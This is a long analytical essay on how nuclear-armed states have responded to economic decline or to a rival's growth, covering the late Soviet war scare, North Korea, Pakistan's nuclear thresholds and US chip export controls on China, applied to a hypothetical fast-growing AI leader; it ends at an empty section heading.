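In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that economic decline was the main cause of the Cold War's end. The Soviet Union could no longer afford its army and its empire. Western and Japanese companies were also spreading research and production across borders, while the Soviet Union was isolated from them and had to develop everything alone. Retreat would save money and improve its access to the West. Brooks and Wohlforth pay special attention to hardliners,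 who disliked Gorbachev's ideas but faced the same economic pressures. They conclude that many of the new ideas were largely a product of decline. Wohlforth has also argued that a declining state facing a stronger superpower does best to appease it.

Other scholars give more weight to people. English's reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, faults them for neglecting the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev. The historian Jeremi Suri, in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, thinks a convincing account must feature leaders prominently, particularly Gorbachev and Reagan, as well as economic and social change. Domestic politics mattered too, because the Politburo, the small committee that ran the country, might have chosen a leader other than Gorbachev in 1985. One contender was Grigory Romanov, who had declared in November 1983 that the international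 situation was "white hot".

The historian Mark Kramer raised the sharper objection that decline doesn't explain why the Soviet retreat took so long. Politburo records from as early as 1980 show extensive worry about the country's relative power, yet in Kramer's view none of Gorbachev's three predecessors would have considered his liberal reforms.

Trachtenberg replies that the retreat had already begun. In December 1981 the Politburo discussed Poland, where Solidarity, an independent trade union, was threatening communist rule. Andropov said that Soviet troops would stay out even if Solidarity took over the country. He warned that the West would respond to an invasion with heavy economic sanctions, and said the leaders had to think of their own country first. Nobody at the meeting disagreed. Kramer regards the remark as an anomaly, and it was never tested, because the Polish government crushed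 Solidarity on its own three days later. But Trachtenberg's reading is more convincing, because the Polish leader had asked for a promise of Soviet help in case the crackdown failed, and Moscow refused even though the refusal might have stopped him from acting.

Economic decline therefore explains why Soviet leaders wanted to reduce their commitments, but not how they would treat the United States while doing so. Andropov was willing to lose Poland, and in the same year he ordered the KGB to prepare for an American nuclear attack. The Soviet Union then closely fitted Dale Copeland's description of the most dangerous kind of state, one that is militarily strong but economically weaker than its rival.

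### Operation RYAN

In May 1981, Andropov told a closed conference of KGB officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence would work together to detect the preparations. They called the effort RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack.

Much of the work was crude. Fischer describes orders to KGB officers in London to look for lights on late at night in government offices, mass slaughter of cattle and a rise in the price paid to blood donors, who are unpaid in Britain. From February 1983 the officers had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. None of those who reported on politics believed that an attack was imminent, but they sent alarming reports anyway because Moscow wanted them, so the evidence reaching the leadership reflected its own fears.

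American actions added to Soviet alarm. From early 1981, American bombers flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned away at the last moment. That summer, a fleet of 83 allied ships slipped past Soviet surveillance into northern waters. Fischer thinks RYAN may have been partly a response to these operations, which were meant to keep Moscow uncertain. In late 1983, the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners feared the missiles could hit command posts around Moscow within minutes. The missiles' range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources believed it was 2,500.

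### The KGB's index of Soviet power

The KGB also tried to measure the danger with a computer model. The fullest account of the model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The American government kept the review secret until 2015.

The KGB started running the model in 1979. It contained 40,000 weighted items of data on military, political and economic strength, which about 200 employees kept up to date. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and natural resources. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and scored the Soviet Union relative to that. The KGB reported the Soviet score to the Politburo once a month.

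| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The declassified text also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score falling that low, but censors have blacked out its source. The board found no link between the model and Soviet war plans, and no sign that the Politburo had decided what to do at any particular score. It could not tell how much the model influenced the leadership. Fischer mentions a KGB computer program behind the gloomy forecast of 1981 but gives no scores, so the numbers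 come only from the board's report.

Even so, the index is a rare case of a nuclear power quantifying how far behind it could safely fall. That threshold, a score of 40, is surprisingly high. At that score, the United States would have been only two and a half times as strong as the Soviet Union, far short of the hundredfold lead in Sytsma's model. If the score had depended on output alone, an AI leader whose economy doubled every year would push a rival that was not growing from 60 to 40 in seven months, and from 45 to 40 in two.

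The threshold was probably much too cautious. The model's designers chose the factors they thought had decided the Second World War, when the side with more factories could replace its losses and outlast the other. Output matters far less in a nuclear war that might be over in a day. Maddison estimates that Soviet output had fallen to 34 per cent of the American level by 1990, yet Moscow had not launched an attack. But a government can act on a bad model, and the board points out that most top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers and may have trusted a calculation that looked scientific.

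The Soviet military had more direct reasons to worry. None of its bombers stood ready for immediate take-off, and only 15 to 18 per cent of its missile submarines were usually at sea. The board estimated that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could have delivered about 1,500 warheads, a quarter of the 6,100 their planners thought they needed. That would still have been enough to destroy every large American city. The Soviet deterrent was secure by the usual academic standard, but Soviet planners judged it by what they would need to fight a nuclear war.

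The Soviet Union responded by preparing to launch its missiles sooner. In early 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. By the middle of the decade, they could do so within 20 minutes. Such changes made the deterrent harder to destroy but also left less time to discover that a warning was false.

### How close Able Archer 83 came to war

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. This time the scenario moved imaginary forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert, and the staff tested new procedures for relaying orders. Soviet planners had long expected a real attack to begin under cover of an exercise.

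Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said Moscow sent its European stations an urgent message during the exercise, wrongly reporting that American bases had gone on alert. In a book he wrote with the historian Christopher Andrew, he claimed the world came closer to nuclear war than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis.

The board found support for this in how Soviet forces behaved. From 4 to 10 November the Soviet air force suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them, and some units stood at 30 minutes' notice around the clock. The board had little doubt that the Soviet Union was genuinely worried, and thought that some of its forces were preparing to strike first or retaliate. But it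 could not judge how worried the Soviet Union was, and American intelligence had seen no preparations for a large-scale war.

Fischer doubts that the danger was so great. When the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff questioned senior Soviet political and military officials, none of them had heard of Able Archer, and all denied that it had come to the Politburo's attention. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, who took the war scare seriously, left it out of his memoirs. The KGB cables that Gordievsky published don't include the urgent message he described. Fischer concludes that the exercise made more of an impression on the White House than on the Kremlin.

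The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Air force commanders in East Germany and Poland could have armed their aircraft without the Politburo discussing a NATO exercise. The main danger would then have been the reaction of American commanders, who saw the Soviet alert and did nothing. The board credits their instinct, since nobody had told them that Moscow might fear an attack. If they had raised their own alert, Soviet officers would have had real evidence for a fear that began as a mistake. In that sense, Able Archer resembled the risk Schelling described, in which a war can start without either government choosing it.

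In their 1984 estimates, American intelligence analysts dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. Fischer's *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations* describes three explanations popular at the time: that Moscow wanted to frighten West Europeans into refusing the new missiles, that its old and sick leaders were paranoid, or that the army and the KGB wanted bigger budgets. The National Security Archive concludes that the war scare was both propaganda and real fear. Secret Soviet military measures are the best evidence of fear, because a government that only wanted to impress foreign voters would have no reason to shorten its submarines' launch times in secret.

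### Whether an AI leader's rival would do the same

By Maddison's figures, Soviet output fell slowly relative to American output, from 44 per cent of it in 1970 to 38 per cent in 1985. An AI leader whose economy doubled every year would cause the same relative decline in under three months if its rival's economy did not grow. The slow pace mattered because it left time for the Soviet leaders to be replaced. Andropov died in February 1984, his defence minister, Ustinov, that December, and his successor, Chernenko, in March 1985. The men who had feared an attack most were gone before the Soviet Union had fallen much further behind. In a decline that took only a few years, the same frightened leaders might be in charge throughout.

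The gap was also small compared with those in the AI scenarios. The Soviet economy was between a third and a half the size of the American one, so the Soviet Union could still match American forces by spending a larger share of its output. If the leader's economy were a hundred times the size of its rival's, the leader could spend 2 per cent of its output on weapons and still outspend a rival that spent everything it produced on them. How much that would frighten the rival depends on whether it could still retaliate after an attack.

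Throughout its decline, the Soviet Union could still retaliate against a nuclear attack. Gorbachev could give up Eastern Europe, which had served as a buffer against invasion, because no country would invade a state with thousands of nuclear warheads. The Soviet leadership lived with slower growth for almost twenty years and was most alarmed when it thought new missiles could destroy its command posts before it could respond. This suggests that building a missile shield would be riskier for a country leading in AI than building factories, although the KGB also counted economic weakness as a danger in its model.

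Soviet officials mostly blamed their own system for the decline. Kryuchkov complained about planning and discipline, and Ogarkov about a government that could not let its people have computers. The United States and its allies did restrict sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders could hope that retreat would improve relations and bring more trade. If the AI leader denied a rival its technology, as in the scenario Davidson considers most likely, the rival could blame the leader for its decline and would have much less to gain from cooperating.

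Gorbachev also expected his reforms to save the Soviet Union, and by the time it was clear that they might destroy it, he had already given up Eastern Europe. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power to keep the country together, but their coup failed within three days. Later leaders know that the Soviet Union collapsed, which Vladimir Putin has called a geopolitical catastrophe. A government that sees it that way is less likely to respond to decline with concessions.

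Even a closer match would be weak evidence, because it would still be only one case, and it gets attention as a precedent because it ended peacefully. If half of all such declines led to nuclear war, the first would still have had an even chance of avoiding it.

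## North Korea and Pakistan beside much richer rivals

The Soviet decline is a poor guide to how a nuclear state behaves when its rival is ten or a thousand times as rich. North Korea already has a wealth gap like this with the United States and South Korea, and Pakistan has one with India.

### What a thousandfold advantage has bought

Winter-Levy estimates a thousandfold gap, which would put North Korea's output at about 0.1 per cent of the three countries' combined total. A rival might have a larger share than that in Davidson's 99 per cent scenario. If two economies started at the same size and only one grew, it would have to double ten times to open a thousandfold gap.

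This advantage has given the United States and South Korea very little leverage. North Korea tested six nuclear weapons between 2006 and 2017 and built missiles that can reach the American mainland. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that efforts to coerce nuclear-armed states with sanctions, information campaigns and hacking have an "extremely mixed" record, and that even that is generous.

The harshest economic pressure on North Korea came in 2016 and 2017, when UN Security Council resolutions banned most of its exports and limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year, about as much as Americans use in 40 minutes. The North Korean foreign ministry called the last of these resolutions an act of war. Exports fell by more than 80 per cent in 2018, but Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, neither attacked anyone nor gave up his weapons. In February 2019 he offered to dismantle his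 main nuclear complex if the main sanctions ended, and President Trump refused. North Korea remained under sanctions despite its weapons, and the richer side had not been able to force it to disarm.

### Conflict as an auction in risk

James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side could win even if it cared less about the prize. He argues that nuclear weapons turn an intense conflict into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, or even some nuclear damage. A state losing on the battlefield can keep bidding because it still has its warheads.

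A simple calculation shows why wealth matters so little in such an auction. Suppose a government can either give up whatever is in dispute or stand firm, which keeps it unless nuclear war breaks out. Standing firm is worthwhile as long as

risk of nuclear war < value of what is in dispute / cost of nuclear war

If the United States demanded that Kim give up power, he would lose almost as much by agreeing as he would in a war, so he would accept almost any risk of war rather than agree. If Americans thought that losing several cities would be 200 times as bad as leaving Kim in power, their government should accept no more than a 0.5 per cent risk of losing those cities to remove him. This calculation does not include the size of either economy. If growth made American cities twice as valuable and changed nothing else, the American limit would fall to 0.25 per cent, so getting richer could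 weaken the United States' bargaining position.

Like Winter-Levy, Fearon concludes that even massive growth from AGI would not allow a country to conquer a nuclear-armed state. But he thinks better weapons could help the country seize marginal territory that its rival cares less about. By the same reasoning, the rival's nuclear threats would protect its capital city much better than its claim to an asteroid.

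North Korea is weaker evidence for this argument than it first appears. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, and Fearon thinks that without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally it would be almost helpless against a determined great power. But North Korea had China as an ally and enough artillery near the border to devastate Seoul, and it survived for more than fifty years between the Korean War and its first nuclear test. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing its main nuclear complex but held back, partly because it feared starting a war. Nuclear weapons have made an invasion even more dangerous, but it is hard to tell how much of North Korea's safety depends on them.

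North Korea's case supports an AI leader outgrowing a rival rather than threatening it. Threats have achieved little, and a poor nuclear state can survive while its neighbours get richer. The two Koreas had similar incomes per person in the early 1970s. South Korea's economy is now nearly 60 times the size of the North's, and the Kim family is still in power.

North Korea also shows how much harm a state with a negligible share of output can do. Besides threatening Seoul, it helped Syria build a nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. In late 2024 it sent about 10,000 soldiers to help Russia fight Ukraine. A few months later its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange, according to the FBI. The theft equaled roughly a twentieth of North Korea's annual output, and such hackers would have more to steal in a richer world.

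### India's growing lead over Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. According to World Bank figures, India's economy was then nearly seven times the size of Pakistan's at market exchange rates and is now about ten times the size. In 1998 the gap came almost entirely from India's larger population. The average Indian is now nearly twice as rich as the average Pakistani, but Pakistan's relative decline, like the Soviet Union's, has been slow.

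Nuclear weapons gave Pakistan a cheap way to offset India's size. *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan* (Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini, 2002) reports that Aslam Beg, Pakistan's former army chief, put the cost of the nuclear programme from 1975 to 1989 at around $200 million. Beg had reasons to make the programme look efficient, but even ten times that amount would have been only about half a per cent of Pakistan's output over those years. India's army was three times the size of Pakistan's, its air force five times and its navy six times, but Beg thought 75 to 90 nuclear weapons would be enough to make up for this.

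### When Pakistan would use nuclear weapons

The two Italian physicists published their report in January 2002, when the Indian and Pakistani armies were mobilised along the border. They had asked General Khalid Kidwai, the head of the army division that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, when Pakistan would use it. He told them that Pakistan would do so only if its existence as a state were at stake, and gave four examples:

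- India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory.
- India destroys a large part of its land or air forces.
- India strangles its economy.
- India destabilises it politically or creates large-scale subversion inside the country.

A footnote gives a naval blockade and stopping the waters of the Indus as examples of economic strangling. Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini say that their quotations from the meetings convey the precise meaning but perhaps not the exact words, so the list can't be read as closely as a legal text. When they told Kidwai that his conditions seemed too broad and vague, he replied that rational leaders would stay well away from them. The vagueness may have helped Pakistan, since India could not work out how much pressure it could safely apply.

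The list does not include India's economic growth, although India's economy was already about seven times the size of Pakistan's. Abdul Sattar, then Pakistan's foreign minister, told the same visitors that his country's priorities were to revive the economy, improve government and end corruption. Like the Soviet officials of the 1980s, he blamed his country's economic trouble largely on problems at home.

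Wealth still matters indirectly to Kidwai's conditions. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *What Are the Requirements for Pakistan to Field an Effective Minimum Deterrent* connects them to India's greater size, economic strength and military power, which might let India threaten Pakistan's existence without using nuclear weapons. A richer India can afford more warships for a blockade and more dams on the rivers. Growth might therefore bring India closer to Kidwai's thresholds, though growth itself would not cross any of them.

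Kidwai also said in 2002 that Pakistan's nuclear programme did not include nuclear artillery "at the moment". Over the following years, Indian officers worked on plans for fast, limited attacks that would seize some territory before Pakistan could justify a nuclear response. In April 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, meant to be used against Indian troops who had crossed the border. The physicists had expected Pakistan to diversify its arsenal to make its threats more credible, and warned that this would also make nuclear use in a crisis more likely. An AI leader's rival would have even more reason to deploy weapons like these, because it would have no hope of matching the leader's conventional forces.

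### Attacks under nuclear cover

A secure arsenal can also make the poorer state bolder. Fair, a political scientist who studies Pakistan's army, argues that Pakistan uses its nuclear weapons to deter India from responding to terrorist attacks and to extract money from the United States and others. Pakistan denies supporting terrorism. The Stimson Center (2013) judged that the most likely route to war was a spectacular attack in India by militants trained and based in Pakistan, like the attacks on India's parliament in 2001 and Mumbai in 2008, neither of which led to war.

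India has since become more willing to retaliate. On 22 April 2025 militants killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied any role. From 7 to 10 May the two countries fought with aircraft, missiles and drones before agreeing to a ceasefire. India was evidently willing to accept some nuclear risk to punish Pakistan, but it did not try to seize territory.

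### The dispute over the Indus

The day after the killings in Kashmir, India also suspended the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty. The treaty gives Pakistan most of the water in the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which flow through Indian-held territory before reaching Pakistan. These three rivers carry about 80 per cent of the water the two countries share.

Pakistan's National Security Committee (2025) replied on 24 April that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert this water as an act of war and respond "across the complete spectrum of National Power". The statement does not mention nuclear weapons, but Pakistan calls its nuclear policy "full spectrum deterrence", so the wording was probably deliberate. Kidwai had given stopping the Indus as an example of economic strangling 23 years earlier.

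India has so far done little to the rivers. According to the newsletter Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026), India has stopped sharing data on floods and river flow, flushed silt from two reservoirs without warning, and briefly held back the Chenab at one dam. Large-scale storage or diversion is still years away, according to *India-Pakistan Water Row* (Vatsa, 2026). But India has invited bids for a tunnel that would carry about 1.9 million acre-feet a year from the Chenab to a river whose water belongs to India. This would plainly be a diversion, though of only about 1.4 per cent of the water in Pakistan's three rivers.

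Pakistan spent much of 2026 objecting to Indian projects on the Chenab. In June its foreign ministry accused India of seeking to "weaponise" water and threatened a response if two of the projects went ahead, according to TerraDaily's *Pakistan accuses India of weaponising water after treaty suspension*. That month the climate change minister, Musadik Malik, warned that Pakistan would "cut off" any hand that tried to take its water. Pakistan's actual response has been more restrained. It plans to build more water storage and take legal action, as Pakistan Today's *India Builds Chenab Diversion Dams, Pakistan Warns War* (2026) reports, and it has repeatedly gone to the UN Security Council.

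A court of arbitration in The Hague ruled in June 2025 that India could not suspend the Indus Waters Treaty on its own. India rejects the court's authority and says the treaty will stay suspended until Pakistan stops supporting cross-border terrorism. On 20 November 2026, India's foreign ministry said there was "absolutely no change" in this position, according to The New Indian Express's *MEA says Indus Waters Treaty stance unchanged* (2026). Malik, a Pakistani minister, was in Delhi that week for a regional forum. He said he would join talks if India invited him, according to IANS's *Pak Minister deflects questions on his Indus Waters Treaty remarks* (2026).

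The tunnel would test Pakistan's threat. A war, let alone a nuclear one, would harm Pakistan far more than losing 1.4 per cent of its river water. But if Pakistan accepted one tunnel, India might build another, and no single project might seem worth a war. An AI leader could take resources in space or on the high seas in similarly small steps, and each time its rival would have to decide whether a small loss was worth a war.

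### Growth and deprivation

There is no public record of North Korea or Pakistan threatening nuclear war because a richer rival's economy was growing. Both have spoken of war when another government cut off their supplies or seemed likely to. Japan, which had no nuclear weapons, went further in 1941 by attacking the United States a few months after the American government cut off its oil.

One likely reason for the difference is that a threat needs a demand the other side can meet. India can open a dam or restore a treaty within days, and Pakistan can see whether it has done so. But no Indian government would agree to stop growing, because that would make its own people poorer to satisfy Pakistan. It is also clear when deprivation began and who caused it.

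But the evidence for this distinction is thin. Both states have faced direct military threats more urgent than a rival's economic growth. The Korean War ended in an armistice without a peace treaty, and American troops are still stationed in South Korea. India defeated Pakistan in a 1971 war, and Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh. Each government probably sees its rival's wealth first as a means of buying weapons.

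Both countries were also far poorer than their rivals before they tested a bomb, and neither could realistically stop the United States or India from growing. Pakistani officials told the physicists Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini that they had not wanted nuclear weapons for prestige, but the two did not entirely believe them. Neither country has ever led the world, and a great power used to being first might care much more about its rank than North Korea or Pakistan does.

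If the distinction holds, an AI leader has to consider which of its actions would count as deprivation. Refusing to sell its chips and AI services might not provoke a threat of war. Pakistan suspended all trade with India in the same statement that threatened war over water, so it evidently did not regard Indian goods as essential. A naval blockade, Kidwai's other example, would cut Pakistan off from every supplier at once, as the UN sanctions tried to do to North Korea. The scenario Davidson considers most likely, in which the leader persuades its allies to withhold advanced technology too, falls between these cases. The rival could still buy food and fuel, but it might have nowhere to buy the machines it needed to catch up.

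## The American response to China's growth

The American response to China's growth is probably the best available evidence of how a leading nuclear power reacts when another country looks likely to overtake it. In 1990 the United States had about 16 times China's output at market exchange rates, and China has since grown by almost 9 per cent a year on average. The United States also has about six times as many nuclear warheads as China. North Korea and Pakistan are weaker evidence because they were never ahead of the rivals that outgrew them.

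### How close China came

The size of China's economy relative to America's depends on how one converts yuan into dollars. Converting at market exchange rates measures what a country's output could buy abroad. Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for the lower cost of haircuts, housing and soldiers in China. The table combines rounded World Bank and IMF figures.

| Year | Chinese output as a share of American output, market rates | At PPP |
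|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 6% | about 20% |
| 2000 | 12% | over a third |
| 2010 | 40% | about 80% |
| 2021 | 75% | about 120% |
| 2025 | under two thirds | about 130% |

At market rates, China passed Japan in 2010 to become the second-largest economy and reached half of American output in about 2012. That share peaked in 2021. *Beijing's Big Problem* (Emont, 2026) attributes the decline since then to deflation and a weak yuan, which shrank the dollar value of Chinese output even as China produced more goods than ever. At purchasing power parity (PPP), China overtook the United States in the middle of the 2010s, though the year changes when statisticians revise their price surveys. PPP is the better measure of how many ships and missiles China can build at home, but its ability to buy foreign chipmaking machines is better measured at market rates.

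Forecasts of China's rise have been unreliable. According to CSIS's *Unpacking China's GDP*, the IMF cut its projection for Chinese output in 2030 from $27.5 trillion to $23.1 trillion between April 2023 and April 2025. A later projection of $25.8 trillion is still only about 70 per cent of the American figure. The harshest American restrictions came after China had stopped gaining on the United States at market exchange rates, which suggests that Washington was worried less about the size of China's economy than about particular technologies.

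### From encouraging trade to restricting technology

For years the United States helped China grow. Congress gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization the next year with American support. Washington limited sales of sensitive technology, but it was usually content to stay a couple of generations ahead.

The United States changed its trade policy first. In March 2018 President Trump announced tariffs on about $50 billion of Chinese goods, and within 18 months the two countries had put tariffs on more than $360 billion of trade, according to Wilse-Samson's *Trade Controls*. MUFG (2025) calculates that China's share of American goods imports has more than halved since March 2018. In April 2018 the administration also cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American technology, which nearly bankrupted it, but then relented.

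Jake Sullivan (2022), President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech on 16 September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, and that its old approach of staying a couple of generations ahead in technology was no longer enough. Three weeks later the government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) say the controls target chips that power China's military modernisation, its surveillance systems and its broader economy. The controls also applied to foreign companies that used American chipmaking equipment.

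Policy has since moved in both directions.

| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 and December 2024 | Controls cover more chips and equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | "AI Diffusion Rule" creates worldwide licensing for AI chips | Tighter, until the Trump administration dropped it in May |
| July 2025 | Government lifts limits on chip-design software | Looser |
| September 2025 | "Affiliates Rule" covers subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Tighter, until its suspension in November |
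| January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 chip | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences cover remote access to chips | Tighter |

The latest rule addresses a loophole that let Chinese companies rent American chips they could not import, for example in a Malaysian data centre. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for AI chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's unit of chip performance. It equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first went on sale in 2022, so any serious effort to train a leading model would exceed it. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Some senators want to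 go further and compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

There is no public record of an American government threatening nuclear war over China's growth, or even seriously considering it. This offers only limited reassurance to an AI leader that hopes to outgrow a nuclear rival. China never got past three quarters of American output at market exchange rates, and the United States had a much less risky way to respond because it and its allies controlled technology that China could not replace.

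American restraint also fits the view that a secure deterrent makes a rival's growth tolerable. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that even Chinese dominance in AI would not threaten America's existence, since nuclear deterrence would still protect it. They would worry about a gap only if it grew large enough to undermine American security. Contrary to their advice, the United States tried to slow China down even though it had little fear of invasion.

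### China's replies

China is falling behind the United States in AI. In May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 per cent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. The American chip controls are partly meant to maintain that gap, so China's reaction to them shows on a small scale how a nuclear-armed rival might treat an AI leader that withheld its technology.

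China's most effective reply has been to restrict its own exports of rare earths, of which it processes about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff fight, it began to require licences for exports of seven of them. That October, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, it announced controls on five more. The new controls also applied to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a technique the United States had long used with chips. China soon paused its October measures in return for a one-year pause in the Affiliates Rule, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

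On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause on new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January, while it negotiates a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April licences remain in force and cover dysprosium and terbium, which go into the magnets in missiles and electric cars. Both sides are bargaining hard, but each has asked for something the other could grant within weeks.

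The second reply, self-sufficiency, is slower. China wanted to make 40 per cent of its own chips by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025, but an older post by the Council on Foreign Relations put the actual figure at around 16 per cent. Xi Jinping launched this effort in about 2014, before the American controls, which have made it more urgent. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) reports rapid growth in Huawei's revenue from AI chips, but cites assessments that China will not have a working version of the most advanced chipmaking machine before 2030.

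China is also expanding its nuclear arsenal. The Pentagon estimated its stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and above 600 by mid-2024, and it expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Researchers spotted the new missile silos in satellite photographs in mid-2021, more than a year before the American chip controls. Fear of American missile defences and precise conventional weapons is a likelier motive than economic containment. Hostile trade policy may have strengthened the case in Beijing for more warheads, but no public evidence shows that it did.

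### How China describes containment

In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing, encircling and suppressing China. Officials now use similar language about each new rule. The foreign ministry called the November 2026 restrictions "typical economic coercion" and an unjustified attempt to suppress China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry promised countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests" if the United States persisted.

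A 2011 Chinese white paper listed the basic conditions for economic and social development among the country's core interests, alongside sovereignty and territorial integrity. China has therefore said officially that it might treat an attack on its development as an attack on something vital. It has not said which measures would count as such an attack. Two Chinese ministries have complained about what the United States withholds, but neither objected to American growth.

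In June 2022 a prominent Chinese economist said that if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia, China should invade Taiwan and take its chip factories. No official endorsed this view, but such an invasion is the most plausible way export controls could lead to a war between nuclear powers.

### Trade expectations

Dale Copeland's theory of trade and war explains why such ideas arise. Liberals usually argue that trade prevents war because war would interrupt it. Realists reply that trade makes a country dependent, which gives it a reason to seize what it needs. Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, argues that either side can be right, depending on whether leaders expect trade to continue. If they do, they have a reason to stay at peace and get richer. If they expect their partners to cut them off, they foresee economic and then military decline, and may decide to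 act first.

A short formula captures the logic. Let B be what a country gains each year from trade, compared with supplying itself. Let C be what it would lose, again compared with supplying itself, if it came to depend on trade and its partner then cut it off. If q is the chance of a cutoff, relying on trade is worth

(1 − q)B − qC

Suppose B is 10 and C is 30. If q rises from 5 to 30 per cent, the value of relying on trade falls from 8 to −2, even though no shipments have stopped.

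An AI leader's growth need not change q, and it may raise B, since the leader will have better things to sell. An export ban raises q immediately, and not only for the banned goods, because the rival will wonder what will be banned next. The damage also grows with the value of the technology. If AI doubled both B and C, the rival would lose 0.8 instead of 0.4 for each extra percentage point of q. An export ban could therefore alarm a rival more than the gap does, especially when the leader's AI is most valuable.

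A large gap could still be dangerous. Copeland wants trade relations in which neither side fears a steep relative decline, but outgrowing a rival causes such a decline. He also concedes that open trade helps the weaker side catch up, and an AI leader would have to prevent that diffusion.

Copeland's main precedent is Japan's attack after the American oil embargo of 1941. He compares Japan's need for oil to China's need for Taiwanese chips, and in August 2022 he advised Washington to assure Beijing that it could keep buying the chips, even if it could not buy the Dutch machines used to make them. Less than seven weeks later, the United States banned sales to China of the best AI chips, most of which Taiwan makes. China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since.

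That counts only slightly against the strongest version of the theory, because China's expectations may never have collapsed. It could still buy ordinary chips, rent or smuggle advanced ones and, from early 2026, apply for the H200. It also found other customers. Between 2021 and early 2025 its trade surplus with countries other than the United States rose from 1.6 to 3.8 per cent of its output, according to RAND (2025). A bloc that closed its markets together would leave a rival much less room to adjust. A chip embargo also puts less time pressure on its target than an oil embargo. Japan had perhaps two years of oil in storage, whereas chips keep working after an embargo begins.

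The historical evidence for the theory is also weaker than it looks. In his 2015 book, Copeland studies 40 crises and wars between great powers from 1790 to 1991 and claims support in 86.7 per cent of his cases. The political scientist Benjamin Fordham objects that a sample of crises leaves out relationships that stayed peaceful, such as Britain's with the United States after 1896 (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, 2016). He also doubts Copeland's claim that domestic politics hardly ever matters. Assassinations had helped put uncompromising men in charge of Japan by 1941, and different leaders might have accepted the embargo's terms.

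### Whether taking Taiwan would help China

Unlike Japan, which could pump oil from the fields it captured, China could not run Taiwan's chip factories on its own, because they depend on Dutch machines, German optics, Japanese chemicals and American software. McCallion (2022) concludes in *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* that an invasion would cut China off from the inputs it needed to resume production. Pham and Scholten think this protects Taiwan, but they warn that export controls weaken the protection. As the controls force China to replace more of the supply chain, it would have less to lose by going to war.

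But China might gain from a war even if Taiwan's factories never made another chip. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that taking the island could erase America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI. A rival that expected to be left far behind might settle for stopping the leader, and it could do so by attacking a third country that the leader might feel bound to defend, without firing at the leader's own territory.

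### The case that controls make war less likely

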